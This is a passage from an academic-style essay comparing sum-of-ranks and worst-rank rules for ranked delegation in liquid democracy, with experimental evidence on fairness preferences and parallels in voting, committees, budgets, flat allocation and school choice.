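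Rules that combine the total with a penalty for inequality can also level down. Suppose a rule adds k times the gap to the sum of levels and picks the smallest result. The score is 7 + k for (1,2,2,2) and 8 for (2,2,2,2), so the rule levels down when k is above 1. With a smaller k it makes the right choice here, but it still counts the equality of (2,2,2,2) in its favour, which is what Parfit objected to.

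MinMax treats this levelling down as neither good nor bad, which is a milder fault. Leximin, MinSum and all sums with strictly increasing weights avoid the objection because they always count levelling down as a change for the worse, as does any rule that satisfies strong Pareto. Parfit suggested that people who think they care about equality may really care about giving priority to the worse-off, which doesn't require them to see anything good in levelling down.

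### What people choose

Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer recreated the veil of ignorance in a laboratory experiment. Groups of five, mostly students, discussed how income should be distributed and tried to agree unanimously on a principle. The experimenters then randomly assigned each person to an income class, and the principle the group had chosen affected how much money each person received. Their 1992 book *Choosing Justice* reports the choices of 81 groups.

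| Principle | Groups that chose it |
|---|---|
| Highest average income, with a guaranteed floor | 63 |
| Highest average income | 10 |
| Highest average income, with a limit on the gap between rich and poor | 7 |
| Highest possible floor, as under the difference principle | 1 |

The winning principle is easy to apply to delegates. Voters would agree on a limit, the lowest level anyone should have to accept, and MinSum would run on ballots cut off there wherever possible. The repaired version of MinMax works similarly, but makes the limit as strict as the ballots allow. People who agreed on the principle could still disagree about the certificate, because the result depends on the limit. In the four-voter example, a limit of 3 gives (3,1,1,1) or (1,3,1,1), and a limit of 2 gives (1,2,2,2) or (2,1,2,2).

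Dirk Engelmann and Martin Strobel tested the motives separately in a study published in 2004. Students chose how to divide money among three people, and the person choosing received the same amount under every option, so self-interest couldn't affect the choice. Two versions of the experiment, with 30 students each, are especially useful here.

| Payments, with the chooser's in the middle | Total | Smallest payment | Share choosing it |
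|---|---|---|---|
| Rich chooser: 11, 12, 2 | 25 | 2 | 27% |
| Rich chooser: 8, 12, 3 | 23 | 3 | 20% |
| Rich chooser: 5, 12, 4 | 21 | 4 | 53% |
| Poor chooser: 14, 4, 5 | 23 | 4 | 60% |
| Poor chooser: 11, 4, 6 | 21 | 4 | 7% |
| Poor chooser: 8, 4, 7 | 19 | 4 | 33% |

In the first version, nearly three quarters of the students gave up part of the total to help the poorest person, and about half chose the option that helped that person most. In the second, their choice could not change the smallest payment, and most chose the largest total. Leximin would have chosen the last option, because it protects the second-worst-off person next. The most common choices in both versions fit the repaired MinMax better, since it ranks options first by how the worst-off person does and then by the total. The groups are small, though, and the percentages may not hold for other people. Ernst Fehr, Michael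 Naef and Klaus Schmidt repeated some of these games and found that economics students, on whom the original study had relied, cared more about the total than other people did.

More recent experiments with the veil of ignorance have supported both views. In 2019 Karen Huang, Joshua Greene and Max Bazerman asked people about dilemmas such as whether to push one man off a footbridge to save five others. Some participants were first asked what they would want if they had an equal chance of being any of the six. More than a third of them then approved of pushing, compared with about a quarter of the other participants, so the veil made people more likely to favour the greater total.

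Laura Weidinger and colleagues found the opposite in 2023, in five studies with about 2,500 participants. Players in a group harvested trees on plots of unequal quality, and each chose whether an AI assistant should maximise the group's harvest or help the player with the worst plot. Players who didn't yet know which plot they would have were more likely to choose to help the worst-off. Huang and her co-authors had told participants that they had an equal chance of being each person, as Harsanyi proposed. But this can't fully explain the difference, because Weidinger's players could also have assumed that they were equally likely to get any plot. The stakes also differed. On the footbridge every loss is a death, so saving more people is also the best way to avoid the worst outcome for oneself, whereas in the harvesting game a larger total could leave one player with very little.

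## Whether one voter's rank can be compared with another's

Harsanyi and Rawls disagreed about how to weigh one person's losses against another's, but both assumed that we can compare them. This is often fairly easy with incomes and illnesses, but harder with delegates, because we can't tell from a ranking alone whether Ana would mind voting herself more than Ben would.

### What each rule needs to know

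Sen pointed out in *On Weights and Measures* (1977) that a principle for judging social welfare also restricts the information that may count. We can find out what information a rule relies on by changing the numbers for how well people fare and seeing whether its ranking changes. Baccelli defines two tests of this kind in *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2022).

- A rule needs only comparable levels if its ranking stays the same whenever we put everybody's utility through the same increasing function. This can stretch or squeeze the gaps between people, but it preserves who is better off than whom.
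- A rule needs only comparable differences if its ranking stays the same whenever we replace each person's utility u with au + b, where a is positive and the same for everybody but b may vary from person to person. This can change who is better off than whom, but it preserves the relative sizes of gains and losses.

The certificates (3,1,1,1) and (1,2,2,2) show what the tests detect. The table gives the losses of Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee, in that order.

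| Assumption | Losses in (3,1,1,1) | Losses in (1,2,2,2) | Smaller sum | Smaller maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each place lost counts 1 | 2,0,0,0 | 0,1,1,1 | (3,1,1,1) | (1,2,2,2) |
| Ben starts 3 worse off than the others | 2,3,0,0 | 0,4,1,1 | (3,1,1,1) | (3,1,1,1) |
| A third choice costs anybody 4 | 4,0,0,0 | 0,1,1,1 | (1,2,2,2) | (1,2,2,2) |

In the second row, Ben knows hardly anybody well, so even his first choice is a poor one. This adds 3 to both sums and can't affect which is smaller, but it makes Ben the worst-off voter and reverses the order of the maximums. In the third row, everyone finds a third choice twice as bad as before. Ana is still the worst-off voter in (3,1,1,1), so the order of the maximums is the same as in the first row, but the order of the sums reverses. MinSum therefore requires comparing the sizes of different voters' losses, and MinMax and leximin require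 comparing which voter is worse off.

Even both kinds of information together are limited. *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach* (Roberts, 2006) gives the example of a rule that ranks utilities of (8,14) for two people equal to (10,10). If the numbers have no fixed zero, halving or doubling every distance from 10 leaves the information unchanged, so the rule must also rank (9,12) and (6,18) equal to (10,10). It therefore can't give more weight to inequality as the gap grows. A compromise like the sum of squared excesses does, so it needs the further assumption that a first choice is the same fixed zero for every voter. Squaring levels instead of excesses moves that zero, which could change the result.

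The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, without comparisons between people, no method of ranking options can meet four mild conditions: it works for every possible set of individual rankings, follows unanimous preferences, doesn't make one person a dictator, and ranks any two options using only people's preferences between those two. Sen later showed that measuring the strength of each person's preferences doesn't help if those strengths can't be compared between people. Pareto dominance avoids the problem by leaving many pairs of certificates unranked. Majority votes between certificates also require no comparisons between voters, but they can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

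MinSum and MinMax can rank all the certificates using only each voter's order because they give up the last of Arrow's conditions, independence. How bad Ana's own vote looks depends on how many names she has put above it, even if nobody is considering those names. Baccelli argues that giving up independence shouldn't count as an alternative to comparing people, because it introduces comparisons indirectly. This seems right for delegates. If Ana adds a name just above her own vote, that vote moves from level 3 to level 4 and becomes a bigger loss compared with Ben's, although she feels the same about it.

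### Counting from the top

The rules' comparisons are therefore conventions, not facts about the voters. MinSum counts a drop of one place as the same loss on every ballot. MinMax and leximin treat two voters at the same level as equally badly off. In (1,2,2,2), for example, they treat Cal and Dee alike, although Cal still has a delegate and Dee has to use her own vote.

We could just as well count from the bottom and ask how many places above their own vote each voter ends up. Ana, Ben, Cal and Dee are then at 0, 2, 2 and 1 in (3,1,1,1), and at 2, 1, 1 and 0 in (1,2,2,2). Sorted from the worst, the lists are 0,1,2,2 and 0,1,1,2, so leximin now selects (3,1,1,1) over (1,2,2,2). It also selects (1,3,1,1), and the result changes from four votes for no to four for yes. Under MinMax, all 36 certificates tie, because somebody has to vote directly in every consistent certificate and the worst-off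 voter is therefore always at 0. MinSum's choice does not change, because counting from the bottom only adds a constant for each voter.

The best defence of counting places in the same way for everyone is that it treats ballots equally. Ordinary elections do this too, since a lukewarm vote counts as much as a passionate one, and few people think the count should measure the difference. An organiser who wanted Ana's third choice to count for more than Ben's would need a reason that can't be found in the ballots. The convention also makes the result easier to explain. Tyrovolas and colleagues point out that the organisers can publish the certificate with the result. Anyone can then add up the levels, whereas nobody outside the count could check a rule that relied on estimates of how people feel.

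This is a good argument against letting organisers adjust the weights, but a weaker one for counting from the top, because counting from the bottom also treats ballots equally.

We may not need exact comparisons between voters. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, studied degrees of comparability between full and none. Suppose that places are evenly spaced on each ballot, but that one voter may mind losing a place up to r times as much as another. Let the smallest loss per place among the voters other than Ana be 1. Ana then loses at most 2r in (3,1,1,1), while the other three lose at least 3 between them in (1,2,2,2). The total loss is certain to be smaller in (3,1,1,1) as long as r is below 1.5.

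In the election with a leader and ten followers, the same calculation gives a limit of 5 for the short ballots. The leader's loss of two places outweighs the followers' ten single places only if the leader minds each lost place at least five times as much as a follower does. For the long ballots, where the leader loses nine places, the limit is only 10/9. MinSum's choice is therefore fairly safe for the short ballots, but for the long ballots it depends almost entirely on the convention.

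### Longer and shorter ballots

Suppose Ana inserts Dee just above her own vote, so that her ballot reads Ben, Cal, Dee, own vote. Using her own vote, now at level 4, would give a sum of 7. Ben's own vote is still at level 3, so MinSum's only choice is (1,3,1,1), with a sum of 6. Before the change, MinSum was tied between giving Ana her third choice and giving Ben his. Now Ana is sure to get her first choice, and Ben gets his third.

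If the system had Ana copy Dee instead, Dee would have to stop copying Ana and vote directly, which would add another place and again bring the sum to 7. If the new name were someone already voting directly, Ana could copy that person at level 3 and the tie would return.

Colley and colleagues saw part of this danger. Their rules for valid ballots forbid listing the same delegation twice, which would otherwise be an easy way for voters to push their own vote further down their ballots. But the rules allow new names and, on richer ballots, near-copies of a delegation, such as the hub's first three choices in their example with 26 voters.

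Ana can benefit from adding the new name without knowing the other ballots. Any certificate that gives her the new name at level 3 could have given her her own vote at that level before, and her own vote is now at level 4. Adding the name therefore never makes MinSum more likely to move her below Ben and Cal, and the same argument works for leximin. Her only risk is getting the new delegate when she would rather have voted herself.

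Ben can do the same by inserting Dee above his own vote. Eight certificates then tie with a sum of 7. Four are unanimous for yes and four for no, so the outcome, which was a certain yes, now depends on the tie-breaker. In one of the eight, Ana has to copy Dee, whom she added only to protect herself.

A voter with many acquaintances gets the same protection unintentionally, but a voter who trusts only one person doesn't. Dee's own vote is at level 2 because she lists only Ana, so leximin selects Dee to vote directly, which prevents anyone else from getting their third choice. If she added Ben as a second choice, nobody could vote directly at a level better than 3. Leximin would then select (3,1,1,1) or (1,3,1,1), either of which gives Dee her first choice and changes the result from no to yes.

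Shortening a ballot can also change the result. If Ana drops Cal, her own vote moves up to level 2, and leximin selects (2,1,1,1). Ana then votes yes and the others copy her, so the result changes from four votes for no to four for yes. Judged by her original ballot, Ana does badly, because she gets her third choice when leximin would otherwise have given her Ben or Cal. The move makes sense only if she cares more about the result, or about Dee not casting her vote, than about which delegate she copies. She could also get the same four votes by openly voting yes from the start. Lengthening a ballot is a more serious problem because it makes another voter worse off.

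### Fixing the length or asking for more

The organisers could require everyone who delegates to name the same number of delegates. With two names each, Ana could neither add Dee nor drop Cal, so this would stop the manipulation. But Dee would have to name somebody she may not trust, and voting directly would then be everybody's third choice. Since one of the four has to vote directly, leximin could not avoid a third choice and would select (3,1,1,1) or (1,3,1,1), as MinSum would. The requirement would therefore also remove the protection that leximin gave.

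A maximum length is less intrusive, though it leaves short ballots at a disadvantage. It need not cause any votes to be lost if every voter has a fallback, because in Li and Pournaras's simulations longer lists saved votes only when some voters had no fallback.

Another possibility is to remove delegates with no route to a direct vote before counting ranks. Brill and colleagues describe a voter whose fourth choice would then become their second. They keep the original rank, because the delegate is still only the voter's fourth choice. This is sensible if a rank measures trust, but it means that listing a delegate with no route to a direct vote can make later choices look worse.

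The system could also rescale each ballot, giving a first choice rank 0, the voter's own vote rank 1, and the delegates in between evenly spaced ranks. The ranks in any certificate for our four voters then add up to at least 1, because somebody votes directly, and to exactly 1 only if Ana or Ben does so and everyone else gets their first choice. Ana can't break that tie by adding Dee to her list or dropping Cal from it. But adding Dee would lower Cal's rank on Ana's ballot from 1/2 to 1/3, so with other ballots the system would more readily move voters with long lists to their second choice. Rescaling also assumes that Dee minds losing her only delegate exactly as much as Ana minds losing both of hers.

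If voters instead state their losses as numbers, they can exaggerate. A shared scale from 0 to 10 limits how much they can do so, but it brings back the assumption that the distance from first to last choice is the same for everybody.

Roberts distinguishes meaningless comparisons from those we merely lack the information to make, and notes that in the second case we can try to estimate the missing information. Comparisons of losses from delegation seem to be of the second kind. A survey held separately from any vote could ask people how much worse a third choice would be than a second, and the organisers could use the average answer as the weight for everyone. Respondents would have little to gain by exaggerating. The survey wouldn't show whether Ana minds more than Ben, but it would give the common weights a better basis than the numbers 1, 2 and 3.

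### The delegate or the final voter

All of this assumes that voters care about whom they delegate to directly, but they may care more about who finally casts their vote. Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau (2019), in *The Convergence of Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy in a Social Network*, imagine voters on a line from left to right, each of whom delegates to the nearest person on their right. Each delegation is between people with similar views, yet someone on the far right ends up casting the votes of those on the far left.

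In their model, voters therefore rank the people who might finally vote for them, along with voting themselves and abstaining. A voter's dissatisfaction is the rank of their final voter minus one. It works like excess but measures something else, as an example with three voters shows. Nia's first choice to cast her vote is Oz, Oz's is Pam, and Pam's is Nia. Each would rather vote personally than have the third person do it.

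| Places lost by Nia, Oz and Pam | Only Nia votes; Pam copies Nia, Oz copies Pam | Nia and Oz vote; Pam copies Nia |
|---|---|---|
| Judged by the delegate copied | 1, 0, 0 (total 1) | 1, 1, 0 (total 2) |
| Judged by the final voter | 1, 2, 0 (total 3) | 1, 1, 0 (total 2) |

The first arrangement dominates the second if we judge them by delegates, because Oz gets to copy Pam. But the second dominates if we judge them by final voters, because Nia no longer votes on Oz's behalf. The total loss and the worst loss are also both smaller in the second by that measure.

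The second arrangement doesn't last if people may change their minds. Once Oz votes, Nia would rather copy her. Pam's vote then reaches Oz through Nia, so Pam casts her own vote instead. Oz now copies Pam, which sends Nia's vote to Pam, so Nia casts her own vote. Pam goes back to copying Nia, and after six changes everyone is back in the first arrangement.

An arrangement is stable if no voter could get a final voter they prefer by changing only their own choice. Escoffier and colleagues prove that no arrangement of these three voters is stable. If two or more vote directly, one of them would rather delegate to another. If only one votes directly, one of the other two would rather vote than have that person as final voter. If nobody votes directly, all three would rather vote.

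When anyone may delegate to anyone, a stable arrangement exists exactly when some set of final voters meets two conditions. No member may prefer delegating to another member over voting personally, and everyone outside the set who would rather vote than abstain must find at least one member acceptable. Deciding whether a stable arrangement exists is NP-hard in this case, and also when people may delegate only to those they know and nobody knows more than five others.

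Stability is guaranteed for all possible preferences only if the network of acquaintances is a tree, meaning it has no loops. In a tree with n voters, a method that works up from the outermost branches finds the stable arrangement with the least total dissatisfaction in time that grows no faster than n³. Finding the smallest possible maximum number of votes held by any final voter takes time that grows no faster than n⁴. Two people with a friend in common often know each other, which creates a loop, so the guarantee rarely applies to real groups of friends.

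Even when a stable arrangement exists, voters may not reach it. In one example with five voters, the stable arrangement requires the first voter to vote directly. If she starts by delegating to the second, whom she likes as her final voter, she never has a reason to change, and the other three keep cycling through the same choices, like Nia, Oz and Pam.

Restrictions on preferences help more. Escoffier, Gilbert and Pass-Lanneau (2018) consider three kinds in *Iterative Delegations in Liquid Democracy with Restricted Preferences*, where anyone may delegate to anyone.

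| Voters' preferences | Stable arrangement | Voters always reach one by making their best change in turn | Smallest total dissatisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| On each side of a left–right line, nearer people are better | always exists | no | fast, at most n³ |
| If one person accepts another, the other accepts them | always exists | yes | NP-hard |
| People accept those whose views are close to their own | always exists | yes | NP-hard |

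The first row covers the left–right election in which the far left got a far-right final voter. That outcome isn't inevitable, because a stable arrangement exists. A central count could find it, but voters acting one at a time might not.

Escoffier and colleagues also show that when anyone may delegate to anyone, every stable arrangement has an equivalent in which all delegating voters name their final voter directly. Chains are then unnecessary, and everybody simply picks a representative. But asking Ana to rank final voters removes the mismatch between Ben and Dee only if she has an opinion about Dee. Scoring whole paths is a less demanding compromise because it discourages long chains but asks voters only about people they know.

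Ranking final voters doesn't avoid the problem of comparing one voter with another either. Total dissatisfaction adds Nia's ranks to Oz's, just as MinSum adds levels, and a final voter's rank also depends on how many people come before them. The model's other two goals, limiting the power of the strongest final voter and reducing abstentions, don't require comparing voters' ranks, because they count votes and people.

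## The same choice in elections, committees and matching

Elections, committee selection and the allocation of flats and school places also turn people's rankings into a joint result. In each case, some rules minimise the sum of the ranks people receive and others minimise the worst rank. Comparing these rules with MinSum and MinMax shows which difficulties come from delegation and which come from the rules themselves.

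### Electing one winner

Suppose that five voters rank four candidates.

| Voters | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four voters | x | y | z | w |
| One voter | y | z | w | x |

The Borda count gives a candidate three points for each first place, two for each second, one for each third and none for a last place. The candidate with the most points always has the smallest sum of ranks. That sum is 8 for x (four first places and one fourth place), 9 for y, 14 for z and 19 for w, so x wins.

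Brams and Kilgour proposed a different procedure in *Fallback Bargaining* (2001). Each voter's list starts with their first choice and gains their next choice at each step, until some candidate is on every list. If four voters rank x first and y second, and a fifth ranks y first and z second, y wins once the second choices are added. The winner is always a candidate with the smallest worst rank. In this example, the worst ranks are 2 for y, 3 for z and 4 for both x and w. MinMax finds its limit in the same way, by admitting ballot entries one level at a time.

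Brams and Kilgour point out that the result may change if agreement doesn't have to be unanimous. If four voters out of five are enough, the procedure stops at the first choices and elects x. Under unanimity, a candidate can also lose despite beating every other in a two-way vote, as x would here by four to one. In return, unanimity guarantees two bargainers a winner who is at least middling in both rankings, because two lists that each contain more than half of the options must have one in common. Three voters have no such guarantee, since every option is somebody's last choice if they rank a b c, b c a and c a b.

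Fallback bargaining always gives a Pareto optimal result when rankings are strict, although MinMax can select dominated certificates. The proof is short.

1. Let y be a candidate with the smallest worst rank, r, and suppose that another candidate, z, dominates y. Then no voter ranks z below y.
2. Two candidates can't share a place in a strict ranking, so every voter ranks z above y.
3. Every voter therefore ranks z at r − 1 or better, and z has a smaller worst rank than y. This is a contradiction.

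The second step fails for delegations because Ana has 36 consistent certificates to compare but only three levels to place them in, so she must be indifferent between many of them. The fault therefore comes from combining a worst-rank rule with ties in people's preferences, and it should recur wherever one person's position can stay the same while another's changes.

### Counting opinions or voters

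Congar and Merlin (2009), in *A Characterization of the Maximin Rule in the Context of Voting*, worked out which conditions lead to the smallest-worst-rank rule. (They count ranks from the bottom of the ballot, so their rule maximises the lowest rank.) The rule ranks all the candidates, and Congar and Merlin characterise it by five conditions:

- **Neutrality.** The rule treats all candidates alike.
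- **Unanimity.** If every voter prefers one candidate to another, so does the rule.
- **Top invariance.** If voters rearrange the candidates they place above x, this doesn't affect how x compares with any other candidate.
- **Weak separability.** If two separate groups of voters both produce the same ranking of two candidates, the combined electorate produces it too.
- **Duplication.** An extra voter whose ranking matches that of an existing voter makes no difference.

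With four or more candidates, only this rule satisfies all five. With three candidates, the other four conditions are enough without weak separability.

The duplication condition most clearly separates fallback bargaining from Borda. In the example, it makes the four voters who agree count as one. With only one such voter, Borda would also elect y, with a sum of 3 against 5 for x. With three, x and y would tie, and with four, x wins. Fallback bargaining would still elect y if a million voters ranked x first and one ranked x last.

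Congar and Merlin defend duplication when the aim is to find a compromise or protect a minority. They also apply it to decisions in which each "voter" is a criterion or an expert, and what matters is how far the opinions differ, not how many people hold each one. Duplication is much harder to accept in a public vote. Suppose one voter ranks the candidates a b c and another ranks them b a c, so a and b tie. If a third voter also ranks them a b c, the tie remains because a and b each still have a worst rank of 2.

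Leximin breaks this tie in favour of a, because a's sorted ranks are 2,1,1 and b's are 2,2,1. It therefore violates duplication, a condition that people who want to protect the worst-off don't have to accept. Congar and Merlin leave open whether a similar set of conditions leads to leximin in this setting. They also found it hard to extend their results to rankings with ties, the kind that delegations produce.

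### Making losses equal

A group that wants a compromise might instead try to make everyone's losses as equal as possible, which is a different aim from keeping the largest loss small. Suppose two people must choose one of eight options. One ranks them A B C D E F G H and the other ranks them F G E A B C D H.

| Option | Places lost by each person | Total loss | Largest loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
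| A | 0 and 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| E | 4 and 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| F | 5 and 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| H | 7 and 7 | 14 | 7 | 0 |

H has the smallest gap, but both people rank it last, so choosing it is a pure case of levelling down. One fix is to equalise losses only among the Pareto optimal options, which here are A, E and F. The rule then picks E, which is better than H but has twice the total loss of A and a larger worst loss. Borda and fallback bargaining both choose A.

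*Two principles for two-person social choice* proves that one version of the equal-loss principle, which minimizes the dispersion of losses, is incompatible with always choosing from the upper half of both rankings. The example has the same conflict, since A is the only option in the top four on both lists.

The conflict can disappear when the options form a continuous range, such as all the ways of dividing a sum of money. *Compromise by "multimatum"* (2026) scores an option for each of two parties by the share of all options that the party likes no better. A compromise is an option that makes the smaller of the two shares as large as possible. In "regular" problems, where preferences change smoothly and there is always a slightly better option nearby, any compromise is Pareto optimal and gives both parties the same share, which is at least a half. The shares are equal because, if one party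 were doing better, a small move in the other's favour would raise the smaller share. Choices among certificates or candidates rarely allow such small moves, so exact equality may be available only at the bottom of everyone's list.

### Committees and budgets

Electing a committee reintroduces the ties that strict rankings removed. Suppose ten voters must elect two of four candidates. Five rank them a, b, c, d; four rank them b, a, c, d; and one ranks them c, d, a, b.

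John Chamberlin and Paul Courant proposed in 1983 that each voter should count as represented by the committee member they rank highest. Their rule elects the committee that minimises the sum of the ranks voters give their representatives. Another version minimises the worst of these ranks.

| Committee | Rank of representative for the five, the four and the one | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 1, 1, 3 | 12 | 3 |
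| a and c | 1, 2, 1 | 14 | 2 |
| a and d | 1, 2, 2 | 15 | 2 |
| b and c | 2, 1, 1 | 15 | 2 |
| b and d | 2, 1, 2 | 16 | 2 |
| c and d | 3, 3, 1 | 28 | 3 |

Minimising the sum elects a and b, which gives nine voters their first choice and the tenth their third. The worst-case version accepts any committee with one member from each of the pairs a–b and c–d. Of these four committees, the two that include d are Pareto-dominated, because replacing d with c helps the tenth voter and hurts nobody. As with MinMax, the repair is to minimise the sum among the accepted options, which here selects a and c.

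This problem resembles delegation more than electing a single winner does. The committee members resemble the people who vote directly, and everyone else depends on one of them. But the committee has a fixed size, and a voter's representative is always somebody on that voter's own ballot, so there are no cycles to break.

The same choice arises with approval ballots, on which voters mark every candidate they find acceptable. Steven Brams, Marc Kilgour and Remzi Sanver proposed minimax approval voting in 2007. For each possible committee, the rule counts the candidates who appear either in the committee or on a given ballot, but not both. It selects the committee whose largest count across all ballots is smallest.

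If the ten voters each approve their top two, nine approve a and b, and one approves c and d. Electing a and b puts nine voters at distance 0 and the tenth at distance 4, for a total of 4. Any of the four mixed committees puts every voter at distance 2, for a total of 20. Ordinary approval voting minimises the total and elects a and b. The minimax rule elects a mixed committee, so nine voters each lose a candidate they approve of and the tenth gains one.

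Budgets can be divided in the same two ways. *Settling the Score* (Elkind, Greger and colleagues, 2024) studies rules for combining people's proposals for sharing out a sum of money. A person's loss is the total difference between their proposal and the result. Minimising the sum of losses always gives a Pareto optimal result, and so does minimising the largest loss if leximin breaks the ties.

However, the two rules differ in whether people can gain by misreporting what they want. Suppose that three residents want parks to get 20, 50 and 60 percent of a budget, with the rest going to roads. The sum rule minimizes the total loss, so it picks the middle proposal, 50 percent. The worst-case rule minimizes the largest loss, so it picks the point halfway between the extremes, 40 percent. If the third resident asks for 100 percent instead, the worst-case rule picks the 60 percent they wanted,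 while the sum rule still picks 50. Elkind and colleagues report that, with a suitable way of breaking ties, nobody can ever gain by misreporting under the sum rule. The worst-case rule lacks this protection because its result depends on the most extreme proposals, which anybody can make.

### One flat or school place each

In Uruguay, families can join a cooperative, help to construct a building and then share out the flats, generally without using prices. Each family ranks all the flats of the right size. *Rawlsian Assignments* (Demeulemeester and Pereyra, 2022) describes the rule that these cooperatives use. The rule first finds the assignments in which the worst rank any family gets is smallest, then picks the one with the smallest sum of ranks among them, and draws lots if there is a tie. This is the repaired version of MinMax, which engineers arrived at independently because they wanted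 to avoid giving some families their favourite flat and others one they had ranked very low. The rule needs the second step because each family cares only about its own flat and so is indifferent between many assignments.

Demeulemeester and Pereyra propose a finer rule that uses lotteries. The rule minimizes the largest chance any family has of getting its last choice, then the second largest, and so on. It then does the same for the chance of getting one of the last two choices, then one of the last three, and so on up the list. They prove that exactly one set of chances is best. If there were two, averaging them would spread the bad outcomes more evenly and improve on at least one.

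Demeulemeester and Pereyra's criterion differs from making the worst expected rank as good as possible. For our four voters, the lottery that gave everyone an expected level of 5/3 used (3,1,1,1) or (1,3,1,1) a third of the time. Their criterion excludes both outcomes because it first rules out avoidable third choices. It would instead give (1,2,2,2) and (2,1,2,2) a probability of 1/2 each.

The word "egalitarian" can be confusing because its meaning varies within this field. In stable matching, schools also rank students, and a matching is stable if no student prefers a school that has a free place or has admitted somebody with a lower priority. An "egalitarian" stable matching is one with the smallest sum of ranks, so it corresponds to MinSum. The stable matching with the smallest worst rank is called "minimum regret". In work on dividing budgets and goods, including that of Elkind and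 colleagues, "egalitarian" refers to the worst-off person.

### How little Pareto optimality guarantees

Many cities assign school places by deferred acceptance. Students apply to their first choice, each school provisionally keeps the applicants with the highest priority, and rejected students apply to their next choice, until no school rejects anyone. The result is stable but not always Pareto optimal for the students, so economists have designed procedures that improve on it without making any student worse off.

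Ortega, Ziegler and colleagues (2025), in *What Pareto-Efficiency Adjustments Cannot Fix*, give an example with six students and six single-place schools.

| Assignment | Ranks received by the six students | Sum | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferred acceptance | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 | 21 | 6 |
| Alternative | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 7 | 2 |

Both assignments are Pareto optimal, because the first student does better in the first one. The improved procedures therefore keep the first assignment, even though it is worse for the other five students. The second assignment has both a better sum of ranks and a better worst rank, so keeping the first is a failure by either standard.

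Ortega and colleagues extend the example to n students and n schools and show that both the sum and the worst rank can be n/2 times as large as necessary. The sum can never exceed that ratio in a Pareto optimal assignment. Any such assignment could arise from students choosing one at a time in some order, and the student who chooses kth gets their kth choice or better. The ranks therefore add up to at most 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2. If not everyone can have their first choice, the smallest possible sum is at least n + 1, so the ratio is at most n/2.

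If we count places lost instead of ranks, the ratio in the six-student example rises from 3 to 15, because the students lose 15 places under deferred acceptance and one under the alternative.

### Complaints between two people

To check a leximin result, a family has to compare whole assignments, which is difficult in a large building. Ekici, Ertemel and Yenmez (2026), in *Rawlsian equity*, suggest a standard that anyone can check by comparing themselves with one other person. Suppose I would rather have your flat than mine. My complaint is justified if I rank your flat lower than you do. For example, if your flat is your second choice and my fourth, you have your second choice while I have something worse than my fourth. If we rank it equally, a fixed order of priority for that flat decides whether my complaint is justified. An assignment is fair if nobody has a justified complaint.

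A fair assignment in this sense always exists, but it can be wasteful. Consider three people and three flats.

| Person | 1st | 2nd | 3rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rosa | a | b | c |
| Sam | b | a | c |
| Tess | a | c | b |

Minimizing the sum of ranks and leximin both give Rosa flat a, Sam flat b and Tess flat c, so Rosa and Sam get their first choices and Tess gets her second. But Tess also ranks flat a first, so if she comes before Rosa in the priority order for that flat, she has a justified complaint.

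The best fair assignment gives flat b to Rosa, a to Sam and c to Tess, so everybody gets their second choice. Rosa would prefer Sam's flat, but his claim to it is stronger because he ranks it second and she ranks it first. Sam's complaint about Rosa's flat fails for the same reason. If they swapped, both would gain and Tess would keep her flat, but she would again have a complaint. Every other fair assignment is at least as bad for everyone, so no assignment of these flats is both fair and Pareto optimal.

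Ekici and colleagues show that dropping some of the complaints always leads to a single Pareto optimal assignment, which either is the best fair assignment or dominates every fair one. This seems the right way to settle the conflict here, because if Tess's complaint is upheld, Rosa and Sam each lose a place and Tess gains nothing.

The standard is less natural for delegations, because any number of voters can copy the same delegate, whereas two families can't have the same flat. When Ana has to vote for herself, her complaint is that she had to break a cycle that Ben could equally well have broken, not that someone took her first choice from her. Settling that complaint requires comparing whole certificates.

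### Honest rankings

Rules that minimise the sum of the ranks or the worst rank reward some false rankings of flats, as they do with delegates. Suppose that two families rank three flats a b c and a third ranks them a c b. The only way to avoid giving anybody their last choice is to give the third family c. If the third family also claims to rank the flats a b c, all three rankings are the same, and a fair lottery gives each family a one in three chance of each flat. The lie gives the third family a chance of getting a, but it also risks getting b, its real last choice.

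Demeulemeester and Pereyra prove that any rule that minimises the worst rank has this weakness when there are at least three people. Under every such rule, there are rankings where a family that swaps two neighbouring flats on its list changes its chances of getting a flat it likes better than both. A family that truthfully ranks an unpopular flat second can therefore lose its first choice by doing so.

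Letting people choose in turn removes the reason to lie, but the last person may get something they don't want. When there are more items than people, the organisers can compensate later choosers by letting them take more. In *Constrained Serial Dictatorships can be Fair*, Bouveret, Gilbert and colleagues calculate how many items each person should take when nobody knows the others' rankings. They assign a value to each rank, then maximise the sum, the minimum or the product of people's expected values.

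Even when everyone agrees to protect the worse-off person, the fair division depends on the values given to the ranks. Suppose two people share five items and their rankings are independent and random. If the ranks are worth 50, 10, 4, 2 and 1, the worse-off person does best when the first person takes one item and the second takes four, giving expected values of 50 and 53.6. If the ranks are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1, as in the Borda count, the first should take two and the second three, and each expects 9.

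### What happens with real rankings

*The Cost of Strategy-Proofness in School Choice* (Ortega and Klein, 2022) compares three rules using the rankings of 10,131 students who applied to 244 schools in Budapest in 2015. One rule minimises the sum of ranks and ignores the schools' priorities. The other two are deferred acceptance, which Hungary uses, and top trading cycles, in which students in effect exchange their priorities at different schools. Both are standard procedures under which students never gain by lying about their rankings.

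| | Smallest sum | Top trading cycles | Deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1.48 | 1.9 | 2.1 |
| Worst rank | about 6 | 14 | 13 |
| Students without a place | 2,559 | 2,508 | 2,704 |
| Students who lose a place they want to somebody with lower priority | 46% | 45% | 0% |

Minimising the sum also more than halved the worst rank, although the rule gives no extra weight to the worst-off student. It sacrifices the schools' priorities and protection against lying more than fairness to the worst-off. Ortega and Klein found that the ranks changed very little when they simulated large numbers of students misreporting. But under every rule, about a quarter of the students got no place, and they are surely worse off than someone who got their sixth choice. Minimising the sum leaves slightly more students without a school than top trading cycles does.

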